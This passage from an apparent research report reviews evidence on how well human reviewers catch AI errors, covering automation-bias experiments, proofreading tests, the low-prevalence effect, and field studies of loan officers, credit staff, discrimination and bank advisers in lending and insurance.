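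| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category in the table | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions for the task | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen, but most participants still accepted a figure that broke the rules, presumably because it appeared in the table and looked right.

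Participants also rejected correct figures. In one table, 79% of them marked the suggestion as wrong when it was right. Recognizing that it was right required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

These numbers give a rough estimate of both rates in the first section's formula. If the four wrong suggestions were one misspelling, one wrong year, one wrong category and one broken definition, the average detection rate was about 67%. Participants handled about 67% of all seven suggestions correctly, so they must also have rejected about a third of the correct ones. Without the electricity table, the share of correct suggestions rejected falls to a little under 10%. Even at that lower rate, reviewers like these would add more errors than they removed if the AI system was wrong less than about 12% of the time.

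Professional analysts would presumably do better than online workers who had just read three screens of instructions. People who rarely see a wrong figure would probably also reject fewer correct ones.

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that did the task without AI suggestions, so their experiment can't show whether the 69% who missed the broken definition were deferring to the AI or would have picked the same wrong figure themselves.

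### Proofreading without an AI to follow

People miss many errors even when no AI output is misleading them. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes *FinED-Bench*, a test made up of financial documents with about four planted errors each. The documents are mostly in Chinese and include research reports, insurance contracts and tender announcements. The test is meant for language models, but people also took it.

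| Type of error | Found by people | Found by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| General, such as a wrong date or a missing number | 61% | 79% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term or wrong legal reference | 45% | 52% |
| Reasoning, such as contradictory clauses | 44% | 57% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found more of the errors than people did but raised many more false alarms. Between 28% and 43% of its flags were correct, compared with 83% to 85% of people's. Models got credit for finding an error only if they also named its type. If people were scored the same way, they may have noticed somewhat more errors than the table shows.

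These readers knew they were looking for mistakes, and the documents contained many. They still missed more than half of the errors that took financial knowledge or reasoning to spot. Some of what researchers call automation bias is probably just the difficulty of proofreading.

The errors that are easiest to notice may be ones that AI systems rarely make. *FinVerify* (2026), which proposes automated checks for AI agents that do financial analysis, sorts about 190 of the agents' errors by type. Only two were errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity, while 32 involved a wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation. A growth rate calculated from the wrong year's revenue can be arithmetically correct, so a reviewer who only redoes the arithmetic will approve it.

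### Checking what a language model wrote

Language models mostly produce text, and text gives a reviewer reasons to agree. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to review eight analyses of a television company's sales. A language model had written and run the code, and the participants saw a plain description of its methods and results. Each task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers would earn a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

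All eight analyses had at least one flaw, and the reviewers caught none of the flaws consistently. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten reviewers noticed, although this took no statistical knowledge. Most didn't object when the AI explained peaks in sales without considering holidays, a factor familiar to marketers.

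The reviewers also raised some bad objections. A property manager complained that the AI should have used more data for testing its model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice. An adviser with the power to change the output might have insisted on this split.

Virk and Liu had only ten reviewers, so their percentages don't mean much. Some of the flaws in the outputs are also matters of judgement, such as leaving out a variable that might have improved the forecast. But the participants resemble many of the people who will use AI for financial analysis. They know the business and are used to reading data, but they can't check the method.

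Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors in a similar way. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got some suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the difference between the group averages.

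### What the draft leaves out

Virk and Liu's reviewers had particular trouble with omissions. They flagged faulty logic more often than missing elements, and none named the variables the AI should have added to its sales forecast.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, in legal drafting, reviewers can't catch omissions by reading the output, even in principle. A lawyer can look up a citation that an AI system invented, but can find a binding precedent the system missed only by redoing the research.

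That is a little too strong, because reviewers sometimes know what ought to be there. The adviser whose client already holds similar bonds through a pension may remember the pension from a meeting and catch the omission in seconds, without going through all of the client's records. For most omissions, though, the argument holds, and it limits how much time review can save. If the adviser has to gather the facts again to be sure nothing is missing, she has done much of the work the AI was supposed to do.

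In the most encouraging result, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes. Knowledge of the case may also explain this result. The clinicians had presumably been in the room, so they knew what the note should say, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The errors were also so common that nobody could have trusted the software blindly. An adviser checking an AI summary of her own client meeting is in a similar position, unlike a loan officer reading about an applicant she has never met. Even in clinical notes, omissions may be particularly hard to identify, according to the same review.

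### Why the results differ

It probably matters whether reviewers form their own view first. A reviewer who starts with the draft may never consider what she would have written herself. Rosbach and colleagues used each expert's unaided estimate to calculate how much the AI influenced the assisted one. On average, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 in the assisted estimate, compared with 0.55 for the expert's own. Experts resisted bad advice to some extent, giving the AI's figure a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own and 0.74 when it was closer.

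A weight of 0.30 still causes harm when the output is an amount of money. Suppose a claims adjuster working alone would correctly value a claim at £10,000, and the AI's estimate is £6,000. If she moves 30% of the way towards the AI's estimate, she settles on £8,800. The firm's records would show that she overrode the AI and raised the payment by £2,800. That looks like successful review, but the policyholder is still £1,200 short.

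People who give their own answer before seeing the AI's can still be misled by it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made a diagnosis, then saw a language model's answer, and finally saw its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than their first and sometimes worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't help. They tended to rate the biased answers neutrally or negatively, so many apparently sensed a problem but couldn't fix it. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the main odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

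The effort of making a correction also influences reviewers. Beck and colleagues asked half of their participants only to mark wrong figures, and the other half to enter the right figure as well. The second group challenged fewer figures and let more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rightly cites this finding as evidence of automation bias, but the extra step also discouraged people from rejecting correct figures. Overall accuracy didn't fall. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without, and a more detailed analysis found no difference. Making corrections harder seems to have made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

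In a firm, the extra step may take much longer than typing one number. A loan officer who wants to reverse a refusal may have to write a justification and get a manager to sign it, while agreeing takes one click. A study based on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, reported in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), suggests that correcting an AI-drafted reply may take doctors longer than writing the reply themselves. A doctor with many messages to answer therefore has a reason to accept a mediocre draft. People also defer to the AI more as its outputs get harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education.

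The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues gave experts ten seconds for half of the images. The AI overturned the same number of correct judgements with and without the limit, 19 of 280. But the errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. A countdown is also a poor substitute for a long queue, where people can spend more time on one file but then have less for the next.

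An investigator can learn little from time records about whether a reviewer caught an error. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for other differences, slower participants were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. An investigator can reasonably suspect a claims handler who approves denials in four seconds each, but has little reason to think that a handler who takes six minutes catches many more errors than one who takes five.

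*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all used specialists doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive causes much of the bias.

Unfamiliarity with the task and a lack of incentive can't fully explain why reviewers miss errors. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists were doing a familiar task and still performed badly. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants the chance to earn a bonus, and it made no difference. The bonus was only £0.75, for the top 10%, so a larger one might have worked. But paying people more won't help if they miss an error because they don't understand the definition.

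Attitudes to AI mattered more than money in that experiment. Participants who liked AI accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics challenged more figures, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. Suspicion improved accuracy because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, the sceptics' extra wrongful overrides could easily outnumber the extra errors they caught, so the result does not show that firms should hire sceptics. Knowledge of AI may not have a simple effect either. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias.

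### When errors become rare

Errors were more common in all of these experiments than a lender would accept in a system it used. The AI was wrong in 57% of Beck and colleagues' scored cases and in 30% of the later mammograms, and every one of Virk and Liu's analyses had a flaw.

Research on visual search suggests that people miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find. The effect also occurs in professionals. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues added mammograms to a hospital's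 normal screening, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% in a test set where half of the cases had cancer.

If document reviewers behaved like the people searching for tools, 10,000 AI outputs would turn out like this:

| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Missed | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 350 | 4,650 | 93% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 160 | 840 | 84% |
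| 1% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70% |

Customers are still much better off with the more accurate AI, because reviewers miss 30 errors instead of 350. But the review itself becomes less useful. At a 1% error rate, 10,000 reviews remove 70 errors, and they reduce the total number of errors only if reviewers spoil fewer than 70 of the 9,900 correct outputs. Reviewers might stay below that limit, since people in visual search experiments also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare.

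It is far from certain that the effect carries over to documents. Someone searching an X-ray can miss a knife by not looking in the right corner, whereas a loan officer can look straight at a misread payslip and not realise that anything is wrong, however alert she is. Beck and colleagues varied how often participants met errors at the start by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on later answers. But three suggestions are too few to make anyone complacent, and all participants then saw the same high share of errors.

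People may even become stricter as problems become rarer. David Levari and colleagues showed this in 2018 with several tasks, including judging whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became less common, participants began to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted before. An adviser who rarely sees an unsuitable recommendation might likewise start objecting to ones that are merely unusual. Visual search studies are probably a better guide to errors with a definite answer, such as a figure from the wrong year. Levari's result seems more relevant to vague standards such as suitability, where reviewers might wrongly override more recommendations.

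It is also unclear whether errors seem rare to a reviewer. If 1% of the claims in an investment memo are false and errors are independent, about 39% of memos with 50 claims contain at least one false claim. *FinVerify* warns about this difference between the error rates per claim and per memo. A reviewer who checked every claim would find an error in about two out of five memos, which should keep her alert. But she would have to check about 100 claims for each error, and if she checked only a few per memo, she would rarely find one.

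Better models can also lower the detection rate by leaving errors that are harder to spot. *FormaFin* (2026) describes software that checks language models' answers to questions about loan agreements. It caught between 98.0% and 99.7% of the errors made by several open models, but 95.6% of those made by a more accurate commercial one. Rarity can't explain the difference, because software doesn't become less attentive when errors are rare.

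Human reviewers' catch rate could fall much more. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught 80% of simple slips and 31% of conceptual errors. At those rates, they would catch about 68% of an AI system's errors if three-quarters were slips and the rest were conceptual. If only a quarter of a better model's errors were slips, they would catch about 43%, even if they were just as careful as before.

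### The study that nobody has run

None of these experiments measures how often a qualified adviser, loan officer or claims handler catches a current AI system's errors when they occur at a realistic rate. Medicine has a similar gap, even though doctors have used AI-written notes for some time. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes a way to train doctors to review such notes, finds that published studies mostly measure time saved and the burden on staff, and don't show whether clinicians catch errors in the notes.

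The missing study would take place in a firm's normal review queue, with its existing reviewers, screens and deadlines. It would report the detection rate and the rate of wrongful overrides separately for slips, conceptual errors and omissions. Some reviewers would get the same files without the AI's recommendation, and others would record their own decision before seeing it.

The main obstacle to measuring how often reviewers catch wrong outputs may be the size of the study required. Estimating a detection rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 wrong outputs. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers have to go through about 38,500 files to see that many, which takes 3,850 hours at six minutes per file. Few university researchers could pay for that much work, but a lender with 50 reviewers does as much in about two weeks.

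The lender could get an answer sooner by planting 385 errors among 1,000 files, but reviewers would soon notice that more than a third of the files were wrong and read much more carefully than usual. To learn how reviewers behave when errors are rare, the lender would have to plant an error in only about one of every hundred files and wait longer for the result.

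## Do reviewers improve lending, insurance and investment decisions?

Human review does better in studies of real lenders than in most laboratory experiments, though the gains are small. Loan officers tend to improve an AI system's decisions when they have information about the borrower that the system lacks, and to make them worse when they are tired or under pressure to lend. These studies mostly measure profits and defaults, so they don't show what share of the system's errors the officers caught. They also provide very little information about the applicants whom lenders refused.

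### Loan officers with the final say

A lender in Zhejiang, China, has tried three ways of deciding on loans to small business owners. Loan officers decided alone until 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the system has recommended a decision, which an officer can accept or change. The company brought officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, which limited how much extra it could charge riskier borrowers to cover the risk.

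The system draws on over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the borrower online for about half an hour and must record the reasons for the decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the profit on each loan the company approved in 2024 with an estimate of what that loan would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers' terms earned more on average, but the difference varied widely between loans, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent.

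Chen and colleagues searched the officers' notes for facts that are hard for software to collect, such as whether the borrower's family would help in a crisis, or an innocent explanation for a lawsuit. Officers added more value when they used such facts. The effects ranged from 3.5% to 7.5% of the standard deviation, or about 600 to 1,350 renminbi on a loan of 300,000. This supports the argument that a reviewer is useful when she has information the model lacks, but the gains are modest for a half-hour conversation.

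Conflicts of interest had larger effects in the other direction, about 0.6% to 1% of the amount lent. Officers did worse when the borrower came from their home town and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse at peak hours and around national holidays, which Chen and colleagues treat as signs of fatigue. Asking for figures that the AI had already processed was another sign of trouble. Chen and colleagues interpret this as distrust of algorithms, although some of these officers may simply have been careful.

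In July 2024, the company began judging officers on defaults as well as the number of loans they approved. Afterwards, private information helped more and conflicts of interest did less harm. But fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm, perhaps because officers who feared blame for a default became more reluctant to rely on the system.

The average gain is less certain than these patterns. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a set of slides on the same study, lists the assumptions behind the estimate of the AI's profit. One is that a borrower is about as likely to default on the officer's terms as on the AI's. If an officer doubles the credit limit of someone who then repays, the estimate counts the extra profit as her gain but leaves out the possibility that larger debts cause more defaults. The sample also contains only approved loans, so it excludes applicants whom the AI would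 have accepted but an officer refused, whether the refusal prevented a default or turned away a good customer.

An earlier experiment avoided some of these problems by giving only some lenders more freedom to overrule a model. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later for goods. All used a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for adjusting the score and the limit. Those suppliers then moved further from the model's recommendations than the others, and their customers' payment behaviour and later credit scores improved more.

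The fall in credit risk came entirely from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For all other customers, the slider made no measurable difference to risk. Giving the model access to a firm's social media had apparently already removed most of the supplier's advantage. Current AI systems can process far more than that, so loan officers probably have something to add for fewer borrowers than in 2019.

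Suppliers with the slider also took on more credit risk when competing for a customer, but they won more orders. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports larger increases in sales orders across the whole group. By the model's standard, lending more to a risky customer looks like a wrongful override. But the supplier may have been right that the extra sales, which the model was not designed to account for, were worth the risk.

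### Disagreeing at the right time

Overrides help only if reviewers choose the right cases. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, by contrast, such combinations did worse on average than the stronger of the two alone.

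The evaluators were best at disagreeing with the algorithm when its recommendation conflicted with the reasons it gave. If a system recommends refusing a loan but lists a steady income and a clean repayment record as its main reasons, an evaluator can see that something is wrong without being able to predict defaults better than the system does. This partly answers Green's objection that judging a prediction is harder than making one, but it doesn't help when the reasons given for a wrong recommendation are consistent with it.

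Tian Lu, one of the researchers, discusses the results in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already very accurate, and the gain came from a fairly small number of cases. Fewer qualified borrowers were wrongly rejected, and risky approvals did not increase significantly. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

The experiment changed what evaluators could see rather than telling them to be more sceptical. The article's introduction suggests otherwise when it says loan officers "were encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI, as does Lu's phrase "structured disagreement". Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely affected how often they disagreed with it, but made their disagreements more accurate. A bank that responded by setting a quota for overrides would have misunderstood the research. Lu gives no figures in the interview, and a rise in risky approvals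 can be real without being statistically significant.

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made much better decisions when they had both the machine's explanation and a lot of information about the applicant, and their gender bias fell. In some of the experiments that Green cites, by contrast, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The results may differ because an explanation is useful only to someone who has enough facts to test it.

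The US lending platform LendingClub provides evidence on interest rates rather than approvals. Its algorithm set each borrower's rate, and staff then checked some borrowers chosen at random. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared borrowers with identical credit profiles and found that those whom staff checked paid higher rates. The increases helped predict who would default even after accounting for the algorithm's rate, so staff had detected real risk. Woo and colleagues think some of the increase reflected reviewers' caution rather than additional risk.

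Woo and colleagues suggest that the staff interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. But an older Harvard D3 article says LendingClub's checks included calls to human resources departments to confirm that a borrower had a job, which would have given staff new information. The article also cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed a check didn't respond, so their checks were never completed. Borrowers who did respond may differ from unchecked ones in ways that a credit profile doesn't show.

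### People without the model, and models in a crisis

The largest experiment in this area compared automated underwriting with human underwriting, but did not involve human review of the machine's decisions. A major US car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned about two million applications to the machine or to human underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) analysed the roughly 140,000 loans that resulted. The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the human underwriters' loans and defaulted 6.8% less often. They also carried interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, which benefited the lender but not the borrowers.

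The human underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. This is a problem for schemes that send the hardest cases to people. The finding is compatible with Costello and colleagues' results, because a person can help by finding a missing fact but is less likely to help when the facts are all there and the difficulty is in weighing many of them.

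Incentives explain part of the gap. The lender restricted high-risk loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, so underwriters competing with rival lenders had a reason to approve risky borrowers just below that limit. Among those loans, Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's default rate after three years was eight percentage points lower than the underwriters'. A claims handler or loan officer with similar incentives could misuse an override in the same way. But the underwriters never saw the machine's answer, so the experiment can't show how well they would have reviewed it.

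The advantage of automated decisions may also depend on stable conditions. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) studied about 180,000 car loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. Both lenders automate noticeably more decisions above certain credit scores, so Khoei could compare similar borrowers on either side of those scores. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, default rates did not differ significantly between automated and human decisions. Among loans made after the pandemic began, the default rate was higher for automated decisions, by 3.6 percentage points within one year, 9.1 within two and 14.3 within three.

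These figures are hard to take literally, because only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing one of the thresholds raised the chance of automation by only about eight percentage points, so the method multiplies a difference in defaults of roughly one point, and any error in it, by more than ten. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. In a separate comparison, fully automated lenders also did worse after the pandemic began than lenders that used both automated and human decisions.

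Khoei's explanation is that human underwriters reacted to the news. They lent less, shortened the terms and distrusted credit scores that payment holidays had inflated. Individual files rarely reveal that a model has gone wrong for everyone, but an underwriter can realize this from reading about layoffs at local hotels. However, these underwriters judged the applications the automated system passed to them independently, rather than reviewing a recommendation. They also didn't have full access to the factors the system had used.

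Lenders that used both models and human underwriters sent only slightly more applications to the underwriters during the pandemic, because the underwriters were already busy and hiring more took time. A firm that keeps a few reviewers in case its model fails may have too few when that happens.

### Applicants the lender never sees again

All of this evidence is better at measuring bad loans than wrongful refusals, since refused applicants leave no repayment record. Overrides make this problem harder to see, because the lender learns the results of some of them but not of others. Suppose a model recommends approving 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, and loan officers then review every case:

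| What the officers did | Applicants | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld an approval | 7,900 | Who defaulted |
| Approved after the model said no | 200 | 180 repaid, 20 defaulted |
| Refused after the model said yes | 100 | Nothing |
| Upheld a refusal | 1,800 | Nothing |

The officers seem to have done well, since 90% of the applicants they approved repaid, but the lender can't tell whether they were right about the 100 they refused. It also can't calculate a detection rate for wrongful refusals, because it has no record of how many of the 1,800 remaining applicants would have repaid. If 120 would have, the officers found 180 out of 300 wrongful refusals, or 60%. If 1,020 would have, they found 180 out of 1,200, or only 15%.

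The officers presumably chose the 200 most promising cases, so the rest would have repaid less often. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that the model's other refusals were mostly wrong either.

Wrongful refusals are also difficult to define. Suppose each of the 200 rescued applicants borrowed £1,000 for a year at 10% interest, and those who defaulted repaid nothing. The lender earned £18,000 from the 180 who repaid and lost £20,000 on the other 20, so it would have been £2,000 better off refusing all 200. A lender is therefore not necessarily wrong to refuse an applicant who would have repaid. In the lender's terms, a refusal is wrong if the system overestimated the risk, which can only be seen across a group of similar applicants.

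A lender that assigns applications at random, as the company in Zhejiang does, can estimate how a strict officer's borderline refusals would have turned out by comparing that officer with a lenient one. Suppose the strict officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 24 default, while the lenient officer approves 850 of another 1,000 and 29 default. The 50 extra loans produced about five extra defaults, so about 45 of the 50 additional borrowers repaid. This estimate works only if the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did. It also doesn't cover applicants whom both would refuse, so the lender would still need to approve a random few of them.

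This weakens several of the results above. Only about 7% of the applications in the car loan experiment became loans, so the machine's lower default rate doesn't show whether it turned away more good borrowers than the underwriters did. Lu's claim about wrongful rejections is also harder to establish than a claim about defaults, because it requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

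### What German credit staff do

Experiments give reviewers a well-defined task. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Humboldt Institute in Berlin, instead examined how review works in German consumer lending, through a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders.

The banks' systems rated each application green, yellow or red. The adviser at the front desk was generally supposed to approve green applications and reject red ones. Yellow meant that the system could not reach a decision, and the adviser passed the application to a risk analyst, who could decide largely independently. The analyst therefore mostly saw cases that the system had marked as uncertain. An applicant wrongly rated red got a closer look only if the adviser noticed something odd.

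Some advisers notice circumstances that the system misses. One described a man whom the system recorded as having no income, although he was ten months from retirement and had enough severance pay to live on until his pension began. Another recalled handling a home loan manually for parents on parental leave. A person can understand these circumstances at once, but the application form has no place for them. Online applicants often have no free text box to explain them in either, so reviewers may mainly help people who visit a branch.

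The same freedom can hurt applicants. An adviser who works with business customers described colleagues who turn down a sound applicant because the bank once had a default in the same industry. The adviser said a machine would use only the figures, which can be an advantage or a disadvantage.

Züger and colleagues' interviews can't show which kind of intervention is more common. People probably remember the customers they helped better than those they refused for a bad reason. The bank's override statistics might not show this either. Processing an unusual application entirely by hand is one of the most useful things a reviewer does, but the system may then never produce a recommendation to override, so the statistics would miss it.

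In the interviews, some staff called the system AI, while managers explained that it was a set of simple rules. Advisers who misunderstand how the system works will find it harder to predict where it will fail.

### When the advice is discriminatory

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers stop an AI system from treating some groups unfairly. The experiment involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

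To create realistic applicants, the researchers first asked 528 members of the public to play a game in which each received a loan, which tripled in value, and could then return any amount. Participants also did sums against the clock, as a stand-in for performance at work. The researchers trained models to predict how much people would return and how well they would do the sums. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly, while a "fair" version did not use either.

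The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had returned, so they had a reason to choose well. About a third saw no AI advice, a third saw the fair system's grades and a third saw the generic system's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
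|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear bias | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The full results of this experiment show that the professionals followed both AI systems weakly, and followed the discriminatory one no less than the fair one. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results are consistent with both of the Commission's own summaries, which appear to disagree. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow either system.

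The advice still changed whom people chose, so "largely ignored" is misleading. Gaudeul and colleagues found that a better grade made selection more likely, after allowing for the applicants' characteristics. With the generic system, a preference for women became a preference for men. These professionals often disagreed with the model, but their choices still moved in its direction, so frequent disagreement with a biased model doesn't show that a bank's officers are correcting its bias.

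They also gained little from disagreeing with the AI. Most would have earned more by always following either system, and those with AI advice earned no more than those without it. So they relied on the AI too little to benefit from its accuracy, but its bias still affected their decisions.

Removing the AI wouldn't make decisions neutral, because the professionals without AI advice favoured women and Germans. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, also found that loan evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women, partly because of their preferences and partly because of their beliefs about who repays. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the Commission's participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on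 Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) call for monitoring final decisions for bias, which would catch unfairness from the AI or the human.

Choosing between two strangers in a game is easier than refusing a real mortgage, and nobody in the game risked losing their job. The fair system was fair only in a narrow sense, because it could still use income, which may differ between men and women.

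### Better advice or more persuasive advice?

A lender acts on the reviewed decision itself, but investment clients can ignore the advice they receive. A human reviewer could therefore affect both the quality of the advice and clients' willingness to follow it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured these effects separately at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

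A model trained on about a million past loans from a lending platform predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each judged ten loans, once on their own and once after seeing the model's risk estimate. They could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the AI's in 70% of cases and were three percentage points less accurate overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving a banker the final say doesn't compromise the quality of the advice, but it didn't improve the advice either. About 81 of the 270 recommendations differed from the AI's, and a drop of three points implies that the banker was right in roughly 36 of those cases and wrong in 45. These numbers are too small to rule out that most disagreements helped.

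That result is less discouraging than it looks, because the bankers had only the same seven facts about each loan that the AI used, and nobody had spoken to the borrower. The bankers also saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, so some may have disagreed with the recommendation without knowing it.

The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer considered ten loans, received advice and made a final decision. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and a second learned that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group got the banker's advice without learning that an AI was involved. The AI and the banker each gave correct recommendations on seven of the ten loans.

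Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, especially for risky loans. Whether they knew about the AI made no significant difference. Another experiment, conducted online, suggested that the banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable with the advice but didn't make them think it was more accurate.

In this case, customers made more money by following the advice, because most of it was right. But a banker's name also makes customers more likely to follow wrong advice. Suppose it raises the share who follow a recommendation from 50% to 60%, and the recommendation is right for 700 out of 1,000 customers. Then 70 more customers follow good advice and 30 more follow bad advice. The same would happen if the banker had approved every draft without reading it. Human review can therefore increase the harm from the errors it misses, which makes Green's worry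 about false assurance more concrete.

The experiment probably also makes human advisers look a little better than they are, because for each loan customers saw the recommendation that the bankers had made most often. A real client gets one banker's recommendation, even if most other bankers would disagree with it.

Packin (2020) appears to find the opposite preference. In a study of consumer finance, Americans preferred recommendations from algorithms to those from human experts, even after the algorithm had made outright mistakes. However, Packin compared an algorithm with a person, while Yang and colleagues compared an AI alone with an AI plus a banker. People who visit a bank branch may also like bankers more than other consumers do. If Packin is right about most consumers, clients are unlikely to catch an error that the adviser has missed.

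### What may carry over to insurance

None of these experiments and field studies took place at an insurer, and there is comparatively little evidence on underwriting and claims. Kahneman's exercise with 48 underwriters showed how much their prices differed, but it didn't test whether they could improve a price that an AI had set.

Some of the lending results probably apply to insurance claims. A handler who phones the policyholder about a burst pipe, like the loan officer in Zhejiang who asks about a lawsuit, is more likely to improve the decision than one who only rereads the file. Targets would probably distort handlers' overrides too. Loan officers who had fallen behind on theirs had a reason to approve bad loans, while handlers under pressure to cut costs have a reason to uphold bad denials.

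Insurers, like lenders, don't see how the applicants they lose would have turned out. If an underwriter raises a price too far, the customer buys from someone else, and the insurer never learns that she would have made no claims. It does see the claims of customers it charges too little, because they stay.

Wrongful claim denials are easier to count than wrongful loan refusals, because a second expert can recheck the claim file. An insurer could have experts recheck a random sample of the denials its handlers upheld and estimate how many were wrongful, without paying any claims at random.

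## Do licences, expertise and training make better reviewers?

People with more experience of a task tend to follow wrong AI advice less often, but even very experienced people often follow it. There is much less evidence on licences, because researchers don't seem to have compared licensed and unlicensed reviewers on the same AI outputs.

Rules about qualified reviewers tend to treat licences, subject expertise and AI training as one qualification. For the claims handler who reviews the burst-pipe denial, an adjuster's licence, if her state requires one, shows that she met its entry requirements and that a regulator can discipline her. Subject expertise means that she has seen hundreds of leaks and can recognise a sudden one. AI training would teach her that a language model's summary can leave out the decisive sentence. A newly licensed handler might have neither the expertise nor the AI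 training, and a retired plumber might have only the expertise.

### Experience of the task

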